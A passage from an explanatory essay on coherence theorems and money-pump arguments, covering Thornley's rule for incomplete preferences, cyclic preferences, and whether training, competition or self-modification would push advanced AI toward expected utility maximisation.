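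The theorem is also limited because it starts by giving each final state a numerical value. It shows only that an agent with such values does badly by them if it chooses in a cycle. A collector whose preferences among the final cards are cyclic has no such values, and the theorem gives her no reason to acquire them. A reader commenting on *A simple toy coherence theorem* makes the related point that an AI that maximises distant results may well be dangerous, but we would need a separate argument that a superintelligent system will be of this type.

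### An escape for incomplete preferences

Thornley mainly disputes the completeness requirement. The person who can't compare a walk on the beach with breakfast, with or without a biscuit, still prefers the breakfast with the biscuit to the plain one. If offered the trades, she might swap the breakfast with the biscuit for the walk, then swap the walk for the plain breakfast. She would then have given up a biscuit for nothing. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997.

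Thornley's proposed rule for avoiding the loss is never to choose an option you consider strictly worse than one you previously turned down. The person has given up the breakfast with the biscuit, so she refuses the plain breakfast and goes for her walk. She didn't prefer the plain breakfast to the walk, so she can follow the rule without acting against any preference.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule would cause trouble only if it excluded Y because the agent prefers X to Y, even though the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, the agent would then also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken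 X.

The rule needs an exception for bad luck. Someone might turn down X for a gamble that is better on average, and then lose. If she can now exchange what she got for something only slightly worse than X, she should. Thornley therefore applies the rule only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice. Wentworth had proposed a simpler rule, to trade only for something one strictly prefers, but someone who follows it can miss opportunities. A person who started with the plain breakfast would refuse to swap it for the walk, even if she could then swap the walk for the breakfast with the biscuit.

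Gustafsson's stronger money pump against incomplete preferences relies on decision-tree separability, the assumption that options no longer available don't matter. To base a prediction on it, we would have to assume that capable agents actually ignore options they have turned down, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule takes those options into account.

A better objection is that each option the agent turns down rules out others later, so after enough varied decisions it has to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley agrees, but says that this may take a very long time or never happen. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, though he doesn't argue the point in detail.

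### The same rule applied to a cycle

The proof that Thornley's rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences. Applying the rule to the card collector shows what goes wrong.

In the standard pump, she starts with rock and swaps it for paper. The dealer then offers scissors for the paper. She prefers scissors to paper, but she also prefers rock to scissors and has already given up rock, so under the rule she must refuse. The pump stops, and she keeps the paper without having paid anything. But she would have to refuse even if this were the dealer's last offer, and she would then be left with paper when she could have had scissors, which she prefers.

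If the dealer repeats the offer, she can't follow the rule. It excludes scissors because she gave up rock, and it now excludes paper because she turned down scissors.

The rule works better in the upfront pump, where the dealer offers rock minus a cent (A−), then scissors, then paper, and accepting any offer ends the dealings. If she reaches the last offer, she has already turned down scissors, which she prefers to paper, so the rule requires her to keep rock. She foresees this at the first offer, so she compares A− with keeping rock (A) and refuses to pay. This works only because she is prepared to refuse paper at the end, although she prefers it to rock. Resolute choice protects her in the same way and has the same drawback.

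The case for transitivity is therefore stronger than the case for completeness, at least where a violation involves a full cycle. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies without acting against any preference. In the upfront pump, an agent with cyclic preferences must either pay for what it could have kept or be willing to refuse a trade it prefers. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, but the collector meets that assumption, having a strict preference between every pair of cards.

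A capable AI might still keep its cyclic preferences and refuse a trade that would exploit them. Whether it does depends on how it is trained and used.

### Exploiters and competition

An exploiter has to know about the system's cycle and have access to the things it wants. Bales adds that an exploiter can instead use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, all of which also work on agents with transitive preferences. Even if exploiters did target cycles, a system could protect itself by refusing to buy back anything it had sold, and its preferences would still be cyclic.

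Competition pushes agents to avoid losses of every kind, including those that involve no dealer. Yet Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, and their decisions can form Condorcet cycles. The boards survive despite fierce competition, presumably because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. He also cites evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms. This may be because a more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions, which give its preferences more chances to conflict.

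Bales treats these comparisons as suggestive, and a board is only loosely like a single AI system. But he argues convincingly that developers could spend the effort of removing a cycle on making the system better at something else. Competition should therefore eliminate cycles that cause large losses, or at least the trades that produce those losses, and do little about cycles that cause small ones.

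### Training on a scalar reward

An agent trained on a scalar reward can still make cyclic choices. The reward gives each policy one number, which prevents a cycle in the ranking of policies. But the trained agent is just one policy, and the choices it makes can form a cycle. For example, the best policy under the earlier reward for taking the first card in each pair chooses in a cycle.

If the reward depends only on which card the agent ends up with, and the three cards earn different amounts, the best policy has no cycle, but training may not find it. Suppose rock earns 1, scissors 0.99 and paper 0.98, and each pair comes up equally often. An agent that prefers paper to rock, rock to scissors and scissors to paper is wrong only when it takes paper over rock, which loses 0.02 on a third of its choices. That is less than 0.7 per cent of the available reward, so training has little error to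 correct. If the cards earn the same amount, the cycle loses no reward. If rock and paper never appear together in training, the reward gives no direct information about that choice.

Training on a scalar reward can remove a cycle, but only if the cycle noticeably lowers the reward in situations like those in training. Otherwise, training can leave the cycle in place or even create one. A system trained on a reward also need not have that reward as its goal. Some language models make cyclic moral choices. If these aren't just noise, they are what one would expect from training that rarely tests such comparisons.

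### Self-modification

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions unless something counteracts this. Omohundro expects self-modification to have more effect than competition, because rivals put pressure only on weaknesses they are currently exploiting, while a system that redesigns itself can consider every possible weakness and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix.

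Self-modification could remove the cycle itself. To do that, however, the system would have to give up one of its preferences, and Bales doubts that it would want to. Suppose it prefers paper to rock and builds a successor that prefers rock to paper. The successor will pay to exchange paper for rock. By the original system's preferences, that is paying for a worse card. Reversing either of the other two preferences creates the same problem. (Bales assumes that the system cares which card its successor gets, as well as which it gets itself.)

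A rule against trading in circles would often be a less drastic repair, because it stops the losses without changing any preferences. If the system expected many costly trades, it might still decide that giving up one preference was worth it. The argument doesn't determine which preference it would give up, because any consistent ranking would prevent the losses.

Bales concludes that exploitability will probably push advanced AI closer to expected utility maximisation than it would otherwise be, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This conclusion is much weaker than the original prediction. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a powerful AI might still look coherent to us because we wouldn't be clever enough to notice when it goes in circles.

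### Harmless cycles

One commenter on Thornley's essay says that an extremely powerful AI could satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except on one tiny matter that never comes up. No utility function would represent its preferences exactly, but the commenter thinks this makes little difference to the case for worrying about the AI.

How much a preference cycle matters depends on how many options are caught up in cycles with it. Suppose an agent has a strict preference between every two options in a finite set that includes our three cards. Any other option that it ranks below one card and above another also belongs to a cycle. For example, if it prefers rock to a coin and the coin to paper, then rock, the coin and paper form a cycle, because it prefers paper to rock. Every option outside these cycles must rank above all three cards or below all three. We can therefore divide the options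 into groups, with cycles only inside the groups, and assign each group a single utility. We can use this utility function to predict every choice between options in different groups, but not choices within a group.

This works if the collector would never pay to get one card instead of another, because each group then contains only the three cards paired with the same amount of money. The utility function then predicts that she will protect her savings and add to them when she can, leaving open only which card she takes.

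Now suppose she would pay a cent for each swap, however much she had already paid. Rock minus a cent ranks below rock and above scissors, so it joins the cycle. Rock minus two cents joins as well, because she prefers it to scissors minus one cent, scissors minus one cent to paper, and paper to rock. The same reasoning applies up to the million dollars in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's version of the pump. All these outcomes are in the same group, so the utility function can't even be used to predict that she would keep her money if someone asked her directly.

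A cycle is therefore harmless to such predictions if the agent would give up little or nothing to act on the preferences in it. Exploiters, competition and training also have the least effect on cycles of this kind, so they are the most likely to remain in a capable system. They would make it harder to predict the agent's every choice, but would hardly affect predictions about whether it would seek money or computing power.

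Whether a system will gather resources depends more on what it wants than on whether its preferences are transitive. Since a suitable utility function can fit any behaviour, Bales argues that we learn nothing from the claim that an AI maximises expected utility until we add assumptions about its utility function. He gives the example of a system that values every game of chess it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many. It would have a reason to gather resources even if its preferences among three colours of chessboard were cyclic. A system with transitive preferences that only wanted to win today's game would have much less reason to.
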